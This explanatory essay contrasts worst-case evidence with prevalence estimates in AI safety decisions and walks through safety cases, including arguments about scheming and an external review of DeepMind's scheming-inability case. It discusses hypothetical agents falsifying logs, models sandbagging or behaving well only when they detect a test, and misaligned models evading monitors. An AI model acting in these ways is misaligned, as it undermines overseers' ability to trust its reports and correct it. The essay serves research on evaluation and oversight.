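# Which AI safety decisions need worst-case evidence and which need prevalence estimates

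## What do worst-case evidence and prevalence estimates each measure?

An AI model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision) is misaligned if it deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only harm a system causes knowingly, so a joke about death counts as a mistake if the model had no way to know that the user was at a funeral. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsanctioned behaviour" instead, because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and the observed behaviour often has other explanations. The broad definition is more useful for safety decisions because a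 falsified record does the same damage whatever caused it.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR also test models. The pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them.

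This testing yields two kinds of evidence. *Worst-case evidence* concerns the most harmful behaviour a model can show under any condition considered, however rare. Much of it comes from *stress tests*, in which testers choose conditions that are likely to make the model fail. A *prevalence estimate* is an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs across a stated population of uses. Worst-case evidence is easy to mistake for a prevalence estimate. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, warns that many of the most alarming findings come from experiments in which researchers staged a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight.

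### Three results from one agent

Suppose a hypothetical coding agent must log everything it does. Testers build 100 scenarios to provoke it into falsifying the log, such as one where the task is impossible and the manager will read only the log. The agent falsifies the log in 40 of them. Its developer then checks 100,000 ordinary customer sessions and finds 3 falsified logs.

An *existence proof* is one or more observed cases showing that a behaviour can occur, with no claim about how often. Any one of the 43 falsified logs is enough. The other 42 add little, though they help if someone suspects that the first was a grading error. Researchers often settle for an existence proof because the behaviour is hard to find at all. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw zero cases in the first versions of their tests, so they altered the scenarios to draw some out, and they believe that this is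 common in the field. They accept the practice as a way to demonstrate that safeguards can fail. However, it makes the resulting rate very hard to interpret, because the scenarios were selected because the model failed in them.

A prevalence estimate measures about how often a behavior occurs in a particular set of uses. For the agent, the estimate is 3 in 100,000 sessions. This is imprecise because it rests on only three cases. If the sessions are a random sample and the checkers missed nothing, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000.

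To give an *upper bound* on a failure rate is to argue, with a stated level of confidence, that the rate is below some limit. From the same 3 cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the agent falsifies the log in fewer than about 7.8 of every 100,000 sessions. That limit is roughly two and a half times the estimate, so presenting 3 as the ceiling would make the agent look safer than the evidence supports, and presenting 7.8 as the rate would make it look less safe.

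A stress-test rate can be lower than the rate in ordinary use. The testers may have missed a situation in which the agent falsifies the log every time, and some customer may work in that situation all day. People sometimes treat the stress-test rate as an upper bound too, because they expect ordinary sessions to be gentler than provocations. For this agent they happen to be right, since the ordinary rate of 3 in 100,000 is far below the stress-test rate of 40%.

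### What a rate is a rate of

The agent's two rates differ by a factor of more than 13,000, and both can be right, because they describe different populations of sessions. Write q for the share of ordinary sessions that contain the provoking conditions, a for the failure rate when those conditions are present, and b for the failure rate when they are absent. Then:

rate in ordinary use = q × a + (1 − q) × b

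If the 40% carries over to real provoking sessions and the agent never falsifies a log unprovoked, the two figures are consistent when q is 0.00003 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 provoking sessions in every 100,000. But nobody measured q. The stress test alone can't establish how often logs are falsified in use, since a q of 1% would imply 400 falsified logs per 100,000 sessions and a q of one in a million would imply 0.04. If we had only the ordinary sessions, the 3 falsified logs might come from 3 provoking sessions in which the agent failed every time, from 1,000 in which it failed 0.3% of the time, or from no provocation at all. Deriving one figure from the other requires a separate measurement of how often the provoking conditions occur, and some reason to think that the built scenarios resemble the real ones.

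The value of q depends on the *deployment distribution*, the mix of requests, tools and settings a model meets in real use, and that mix changes. If the developer signs a customer whose projects create the provoking conditions in 1 session in 100, that customer can expect about 400 falsified logs per 100,000 sessions, even though the model's measured rate is 3 per 100,000. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls a system "practically aligned" if it does not misbehave on any input it will in fact receive, so a model can be practically aligned for one customer but not for another.

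Much smaller changes have shifted the rate in real models. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool that would do the same job, made the safe one return errors, and measured how often the models turned to the harmful one under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%. Its score rose to 59.3% when the harmful tool was given an innocent-sounding name but kept the same function and warnings.

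Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1, an older open model, on requests for bank transfers subject to a $1,000 limit. When the model could only reply in text, it never gave advice that broke the rules. With the same prompts and a working transfer tool, it broke the limit or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. It would be hard to pick one figure in that range as the model's rate of breaking rules. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. On requests that needed some arithmetic first, the model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

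A prevalence estimate also depends on its denominator, the number of chances to fail. The same three falsified logs could be reported as 3 in 100,000 sessions or, if each session contains 200 actions, as 3 in 20 million actions, which sounds rarer. If the sessions came from only 5,000 customers, as many as 3 in 5,000 customers received a false log. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists an undefined "exposure opportunity" among the ways that data from deployed systems can fail to support a claim.

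A list of incidents can't show how often a model misbehaves. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects real cases and leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Among the cases from Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model), 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview and 1 involved Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing the two models' rates of misbehaviour would also require knowing how many sessions each ran and how closely people were watching. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Developers can get closer to a true rate, for instance by having a new model continue real past conversations, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

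### Loss, tails, propensity and awareness

*Expected loss* is the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. If the invented agent runs 10 million sessions a year and falsifies logs in 3 of every 100,000, it falsifies 300 logs a year. If each costs $2,000 to correct, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. The average harm is the least reliable of these numbers because one severe failure can change it greatly. If 1 of the 300 logs hid a fault that cost $30 million, the average harm would rise to about $102,000. A developer who had examined only 3 of the falsified logs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing that one.

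*Tail risk* is the risk from events too rare to appear in ordinary samples but severe enough to matter. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on inputs from a particular distribution, and notes that even billions of samples might not contain an input that triggers such behavior. Tail risk therefore has something in common with both worst-case evidence and prevalence estimates, since it concerns worst-case behavior but depends on which inputs the model will receive.

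*Propensity* is a model's tendency to do something when it is able to and the situation allows it. Sehwag and colleagues describe it as what a model would do, as opposed to what it can do, which is why both of their tools could complete the task. Researchers have to infer a propensity from behaviour, and one rate is rarely enough to do that. A model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown may have little drive to preserve itself, or it may tend to leave other people's processes alone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model interferes when interference can change the outcome with how often it does so when interference cannot.

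*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. A model that spots a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it expects no real consequences, so a measured rate can be too high or too low.

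It is unclear how much models' ability to recognise tests distorts results in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports running eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and finding rates of attempted attacks on outsiders from 0% to 60%. Some of the newer models had low rates but recognised the test more often, and the researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real.

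### Finding a failure and ruling one out

Worst-case evidence can be used to show that a failure exists or to argue that none exists under any condition considered. The first is much easier because it takes only one good example, while the second requires a claim about every untested input.

Suppose the developer retrains the log-falsifying agent, runs 100 fresh scenarios and sees no falsified log. The retraining may have worked, or the agent may still falsify logs in situations the testers did not think of. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team (people who try to make a model fail) as a process for producing inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce one that makes the model fail. If the red team finds no failures, that is evidence that its own process rarely finds them. Users may still try things the red team never considered, or search with more resources,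 and a capable model might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the further possibility that the trigger exists only in deployment. A model might occasionally take on misaligned goals when given an unusually ambitious real task, and those goals might then spread through the channels AI systems use to communicate. Even diligent testing before release could miss this, because the test scenarios would not contain the trigger.

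Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the difficulty as a theorem. If a model's behaviour can depend on any signal that correlates with testing, such as the style of the prompts, then a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests can produce the same observable test results with the same probabilities. No analysis of those results can then tell the two models apart. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when it did not.

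The theorem is conditional and covers only behavioural evidence. Evidence about a model's internal workings might separate the two models, and Santos-Grueiro grants that behavioural tests can still find violations and put limits on behaviour within the conditions tested. The agent's developer could therefore still make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, but would have very little basis for claiming that violations never happen. After 100 clean scenarios, or even 100,000 clean sessions, the developer could defend only the claim that violations happen less often than some rate x in sessions like the ones it had checked.

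## What makes a decision depend on the worst case rather than the rate?

Whether a developer can accept a failure that happens "less often than x" depends largely on what one failure costs and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an office agent will handle 10 million tasks next year and can fail in two ways. In failure A, it files an expense claim twice, and a clerk spends $5 worth of time removing the duplicate. In failure B, it destroys a company's payments database and the backups, which costs $1 billion.

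The developer has measured failure A at 1 in 1,000 tasks, which comes to 10,000 duplicates a year and an expected loss of $50,000. Nobody has seen failure B, and the engineers can say only that its rate is between zero and 1 in 1 million. The agent might therefore destroy anywhere from zero to about ten databases next year, and the expected loss is between zero and $10 billion.

### Why A needs a rate and B needs a bound

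If the developer could eliminate failure A for $30,000, the fix would pay for itself at any true rate above 6 in 10,000. A random sample of tasks can easily check this. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 duplicates, give or take 20, and the fix breaks even at 60. Searching for the worst duplicate the agent could file wouldn't help the developer decide, since all duplicates cost about $5.

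For failure B, suppose the safeguard is a set of offline backups that cost $20 million and that the agent can't reach. On expected loss alone, the backups are worth buying if the rate is above 1 in 500 million. The engineers' range runs from zero to 500 times that figure, so it doesn't show whether to buy them. Nothing makes the midpoint, 1 in 2 million, more likely than any other value, so there is no good reason to use it and call the expected loss $5 billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, rejects as arbitrary the general habit of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

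An upper bound on the failure rate could settle the question. If the developer could show with high confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1 billion, the expected loss would be at most $10 million, and the backups would cost more than they save. A bound of 1 in 100 million wouldn't settle it, because the expected loss could still be as high as $100 million. Counting failures is not much help at these rates. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, five times the break-even rate of 1 in 500 million, the agent would still have about a 90% chance of destroying no databases during the year. An existence proof isn't enough either, because one destroyed database in a stress test wouldn't show that the rate in use is above break-even.

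A better estimate isn't worth paying for if it can't change the choice. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators may not know which figure in that range is most likely, but the regulation is worth having even at the bottom of it. This is called *breakeven analysis*. It doesn't settle whether the engineers should buy the backups, because their range for the rate of failure B starts at zero. If they knew that it happened at least once in 100 million tasks, the backups would be worth buying, and more research on the rate would be a waste of money for this decision.

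### Losses that add up and losses that don't

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes conditions under which only average behaviour matters. Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" if we care very little about any small number of decisions, because developers have time to notice bad behaviour, collect data and retrain the model. A rough measure of the stakes is the largest loss from one decision times the number of decisions the model makes before retraining can correct it. If the office agent handles 200,000 tasks between retrainings, failure A can cost at most $1 million even if every task goes wrong, while failure B can cost $1 billion on the first task.

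A prevalence estimate is the right evidence for failure A because the harm from duplicates adds up and the clerk can undo each one, provided someone notices them. Christiano warns that even if each decision were minor, the world could still be very risky if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing, since things could deteriorate in a thousand small steps. If the clerk misses most of the duplicates, nobody reverses them, and the measured rate is also too low.

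*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. It proposes judging a system by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and how well the system does otherwise, so that no amount of good routine work can make up for a catastrophe. Whether a $1 billion loss counts as a catastrophe depends on who pays. A very large company might absorb the loss. A developer worth $300 million would go bankrupt and leave other people to bear the remaining $700 million, even if the expected loss had been small.

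The decision also depends on the number of uses. If each use independently carries the same risk p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of 1 in 1 million, a pilot of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of destroying a database, while 10 million tasks over the full year make it almost certain. To keep the chance under 1%, the rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000 for the pilot and 1 in 1 billion for the full year. The same evidence might therefore justify the pilot but be far too weak to justify general release.

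Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) combine several of these considerations in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They assume that nobody can prevent every misalignment incident, and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They write about robots that keep learning after deployment and leave language models to future work, but their three conditions apply fairly well there too.

- The risk must be *limited*. There must be credible limits to the harm, given how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can reverse the damage and whether small risks could accumulate. A frequent failure may pass if its effects are contained and easy to repair. A low probability does not excuse an irreversible catastrophe.
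- It must be *justified*, which depends partly on who bears it. If all 10,000 duplicates delayed payments to the same few hundred workers, the overall rate of 1 in 1,000 would hide the problem, and the developer would need a separate rate for that group.
- The assessment must be *modifiable*. Their example is playground equipment that has begun to burn children as temperatures rise.

The conditions help identify what a developer should look at. But Van Lier and colleagues leave the thresholds to experts on each setting, so two panels could apply the same conditions to the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

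### When someone is looking for the failure

So far the failures have happened by accident. If an attacker finds a request that makes the agent destroy the database, they can send it in every session, so how rarely ordinary users type it no longer matters. The developer needs to know whether such a request exists and how hard it is to find, and a sample of ordinary tasks is very weak evidence about either.

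The model itself may also search for harmful actions. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) imagines ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, and expects the AI to find something harmful that they miss. The rarity of disastrous actions among all possible actions is not reassuring, because the AI is selecting for them. This is one of six reasons he lists for assuming the worst in alignment, and he thinks people often confuse them.

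People confuse worst-case reasoning with the argument that most of the options are bad, as Shlegeris says he did until shortly before writing his post. Training searches through a vast number of possible models, and some researchers argue that most of the ones it could find are misaligned. But training isn't optimized to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. So a developer choosing a training method needs to know how common misaligned models are among the likely results, while a developer designing a monitor for a possibly misaligned model needs to know whether any harmful action can get past it.

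Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message because a scheme that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. The assumption is useful for designing safeguards, but because it is usually false, it is a poor basis for forecasting incidents.

Shlegeris also considers where extra effort does the most good, supposing that the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra progress then reduces the chance of disaster about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%. Researchers who think disaster unlikely therefore have a reason to work on scenarios worse than they expect, though this gives them no reason to believe those scenarios are likely.

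The fifth reason, called "Murphyjitsu" after Murphy's law, applies when success requires that none of many unlikely failures happen. A terrorist probably won't infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data and poison it, but there may be 100 other scenarios that are about as plausible. If each of 100 independent failures had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 63%. This matters for release decisions because a reviewer could reasonably dismiss each scenario as far-fetched and still be wrong to conclude that none will happen. Finally, people tend to plan too optimistically. That could affect almost any decision, but it supports raising a risk estimate rather than replacing it with the worst case.

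Shlegeris reports a suggestion from Mary Phuong to separate when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on worlds where they do. The distinction is useful because a forecast or an insurance premium should include only reasons for belief, and neither the cryptographer's assumption nor the argument about extra effort is a reason for belief.

### How strict should the bound be?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes. The argument relies on losses having *fat tails*, which means extreme losses are common enough that a few of them can make up most of the total, as the one $30 million fault did among the falsified logs. The office agent's failures last year cost $5 on average, which would give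 a developer no hint of failure B.

Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie offers this only as an analogy, since AI developers lack comparable accident data, their systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways those systems might fail. The principle that carries over is that evidence should become more stringent as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. This seems sensible, but it doesn't give the developer a numerical limit. The break-even calculation does, if someone can put a price on the harm. Any price would be very hard to defend for harms such as the permanent loss of human control over AI, so people have to choose the limit some other way.

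Navaie also ran a small pilot to see how often alignment papers report worst-case or adversarial results. Four of ten did, including all three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the only one on robustness. None of the four papers on training from human feedback or the two on models' internal workings did. This fits the suspicion that researchers look for worst cases mainly when they are studying worst cases. But it is weak evidence about the field, because only one person coded the papers and the 95% interval for the overall share runs from 17% to 69%.

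### Is this only expected loss with a large harm term?

A critic could argue that worst-case reasoning is just an expected-loss calculation with a very large value for the harm, since the calculations for failures A and B used the same formula.

The main alternative to expected loss is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general but describes four conditions under which it is attractive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis covers two of them, in which the worst case is either very bad and not improbable, or highly improbable but so bad that eliminating it may still be worthwhile. The other two are fat tails and *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

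Under Knightian uncertainty, the two rules can favour different options. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second option because its worst outcome is less bad. If the chance of being shot were known to be 1 in 10 million, the first option might be better, but without any odds most people would want to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner follows John Rawls in defending maximin when there are no reliable probabilities, there is little to gain from gambling, and the gamble could lead to an outcome one can hardly accept.

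The office agent example shows why the second condition matters. The offline backups cost $20 million, which is little compared with a $1 billion loss, so a developer with no idea of the odds could reasonably buy them. But if the only way to prevent failure B were to cancel a product worth $3 billion a year, maximin would be much harder to justify, and the developer would have good reason to put a lot of effort into finding a bound on the odds.

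Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that the choices of two pet Labradors also imply probabilities, yet the dogs may still face Knightian uncertainty.

Even if the critic is right about the rule, the developer still needs different evidence for different failures. An estimate that is off by 20% is good enough for failure A, but for failure B the developer has to know whether the rate is above or below a tiny threshold. Where there is an attacker, no one can estimate the rate from past sessions, because it will change as the attacker responds to whatever safeguards the developer adds.

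### Does a worst-case standard forbid everything?

A rule against terrible outcomes might seem to rule out every option, because some terrible outcome is always conceivable. Sunstein objected in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. Keeping the office agent off the market also has a worst case, since an overworked human administrator might destroy the same database by hand.

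Gardiner's answer is to consider only credible threats. Christiano similarly counts a failure as catastrophic only if the situation that led to it was plausible enough that people had a right to expect the system to handle it. This helps, but as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it some sort of probability. A worst-case standard therefore still needs some judgements of frequency, and people who disagree about which threats are credible will disagree about what the standard requires.

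The cost of the precaution also matters. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the more likely hazards.

Navaie treats any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise, but also accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Taken literally, these two positions would keep every such system off the market. Requiring an upper bound is more workable, because a developer could meet that requirement, at least in principle.

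### Deciding without a reliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters could base such an estimate on similar past cases, but none are similar enough. They could also use a good theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has an equivalent model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%.

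Track records can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise perfect one who never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart under a standard scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough harm justifies drastic measures even when its estimated probability is tiny and unfounded.

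This is a strong argument about extinction, but it doesn't apply to the estimate for failure A, because last year's tasks are an excellent guide to next year's. Failure B falls in between, because this agent has never destroyed a database, but engineers can study its permissions, the backup system and similar outages. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to public policy and accept that forecasts of extinction may be useful to companies.

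The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and research that reduces the uncertainty. Its follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the institute, accepts that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but calls for a stronger justification for them, especially where a less restrictive measure would work.

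One reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would make things worse, and that a good policy should also hold up if the risk is high. That seems right, and it leaves far fewer policies that suit every estimate. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's position, including the idea that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. *Radical Optionality* also starts from profound uncertainty, and argues for keeping a broad range of options open.

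A developer can do some of this without trusting any probability. It could cap the number of tasks, release the agent in stages, or deny it access to the backups, since the harm and the number of uses are easier to control than the failure rate. Eventually, though, it has to decide whether to spend the $20 million on offline backups. Judged by expected loss, releasing the agent without them makes sense only if failure B happens less than once in 500 million tasks. Engineers who can't estimate the rate can still say whether they believe it is that low, and what evidence they have.

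## What would it take to rule a behaviour out before release?

Engineers who believe that failure B happens less than once in 500 million tasks can set out their reasons in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists car-making, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that now use it. An AI developer could use a safety case to pass a *release gate*, a rule that forbids deploying a model until it meets stated conditions.

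### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that the office agent will permanently destroy a customer's payments database in fewer than 1 in 1 billion tasks. The developer also has to state which version of the agent the claim covers, with which tools and permissions, for which customers and for how long. "The agent is safe" would be useless as a claim, because nobody could say what evidence would refute it.

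The developer then divides the claim into sub-claims that are easier to check. The agent can destroy a database for good only if it deletes both the live copy and the backups, so the developer might argue that it can't delete the backups. The evidence could be the permission settings, plus a stress test in which engineers ordered the agent to delete the backups and it was unable to. The argument also assumes, for example, that no customer will give the agent wider permissions and that nobody has left a backup password in a folder it can read. Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn a claim a *defeater*. If someone finds such a password, the sub-claim fails, however good the rest of the evidence is.

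Small doubts about an argument's assumptions add up. If the argument needs five independent assumptions and the engineers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 77% sure of all five. The remaining 23% chance that at least one is false matters far more than whether the claimed rate is 1 in 1 billion or 1 in 2 billion.

### Why passed tests can't prove "never"

As with the log-falsifying agent, a single failure would disprove the claim that the office agent will never destroy a database, but even a million tasks without one wouldn't prove it. A developer who finds a failure can fix the agent or narrow the claim to exclude the situation that caused it. Narrowing the claim is reasonable if the developer can enforce the new limit, for instance by refusing to run the agent for customers who grant it wide permissions. Only adding the words "except under unusual instructions" would exclude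 the failure from the claim without making customers any safer.

Tests that find no sign of a behaviour are evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the tests would be to miss the behaviour if it were there. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests then find no sign of it. If the full set of tests would miss the ability only 5% of the time, the chance that the model has it drops to about 1.2%. If they would miss it 80% of the time, perhaps because they are unlike real work or because the model was holding back, the chance drops only to about 17%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, since they would share the same weakness.

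### Four arguments about scheming

In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked out with several other organisations how a developer might argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by *scheming*. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

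P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes a catastrophe, if it schemes)

The product is small if any one factor is small enough, so a developer can choose which factor to argue about. Balesni and colleagues didn't expect anyone to calculate reliable probabilities with the formula, but it helps show what each argument has to establish.

A developer might argue that the model *cannot scheme*, because it can't work out that hiding its goals would help it achieve them, or can't act on the idea. This claim requires worst-case evidence because one clear success at scheming would disprove it, however rarely the ability would show up in ordinary use. Testers therefore have to draw out something close to the model's best performance and rule out *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Even a sound argument of this kind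 doesn't rule out every danger. Balesni and colleagues point out that people have trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, and such a model could do harm without being able to scheme.

Alternatively, the developer can concede that the model may scheme, but argue that it *cannot cause serious harm* even if nobody tries to stop it. This also requires worst-case evidence, about abilities such as sabotaging AI research or persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The harm a model can do with these abilities depends heavily on the setting. For example, a model with superhuman persuasive ability can't use it if its only output is a label on each document it sorts.

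Once a model could do serious harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent it. Balesni and colleagues propose a contest in which a blue team defends the safeguards, a red team tries to show they are inadequate, and a judge decides which of the red team's objections are serious and fair. The contest ends when the red team has no more objections that the judge accepts, and it can reopen after release.

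This argument needs both kinds of evidence, because the testers search for the most damaging attempt they can find and then measure how often the safeguards stop it. The risk implied by that rate depends on what people do when they catch the model. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. If the company shuts the model down the first time it is caught, the model has a 5% chance of succeeding. If people dismiss the alerts and the model tries 20 times, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

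The measured rate will also be too optimistic if the model is better than the red team at defeating safeguards, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. Red-team members who own shares in the developer have a financial reason not to delay a release. Human reviewers may become less vigilant after months without an incident. Anyone who steals the model can run it without safeguards.

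The remaining argument is that the model is *aligned*, so it won't scheme even if it can. Testers can search for the worst case by giving the model tempting opportunities to misbehave and seeing whether it takes them. But the developer also needs a rate, because the model will have many more opportunities after release than it did in testing. If it misbehaved in 1 in 10,000 tempting situations, it would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 such tests. A developer could also identify features of training that have produced scheming in experiments and show that its own model's training lacked them. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought both kinds of evidence were too weak to be the main argument in a safety case, though useful as support.

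Claims about ability are easy to confuse with claims about alignment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the heading "intrinsic argument" both for a system that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and for one whose training makes it refuse dangerous requests. The second system may still be fully capable of the harm, and someone who obtained it might be able to train the refusals away. A developer would need to test the first system for ability and the second for propensity.

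### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme. The top-level claim was that the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. This meant DeepMind did not have to prove that the model was aligned, which would have been harder.

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. To cause severe harm under similar oversight, a misaligned model would therefore need to be as good as a top human at *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight. It would also need at least basic *situational awareness*, the ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting. Because the model would need both abilities, DeepMind had to show only that it lacked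 one of them.

DeepMind built five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on them overall. DeepMind concluded that the model lacked these abilities and therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming. The evaluations are evidence only that the model lacks the abilities, because DeepMind's conclusion about harm also depends on its reasoning about oversight, which no test of the model can confirm.

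The judgements that the model lacks stealth and that it lacks situational awareness aren't fully independent. If the model was sandbagging, for example, both sets of results would be wrong at once. So even if DeepMind were 90% sure of each judgement, it couldn't be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one of the abilities, as it could if the judgements were independent.

### What outside reviewers found

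A team of six spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case and published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026). They praised DeepMind for making its argument and some of its own doubts unusually explicit, and for releasing the evaluations. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people defending their own work.

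They looked for counterexamples to the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and found two.

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

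Nobody involved needed any stealth. They had access to an important system, and the usual checks failed.

CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss falls well short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers chose that threshold themselves because DeepMind didn't define severe harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. Still, if one bad change can get through by accident, a misaligned model with the same access might not need the stealth of a top human to get one through on purpose. That possibility weakens the argument even if every evaluation result is correct.

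The reviewers judged the evaluations by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. It had also tested little more than the model itself, whereas a deployed system includes tools, memory, instructions and human supervisors. A model could learn things about its situation from memory and instructions that it would not have worked out in a test.

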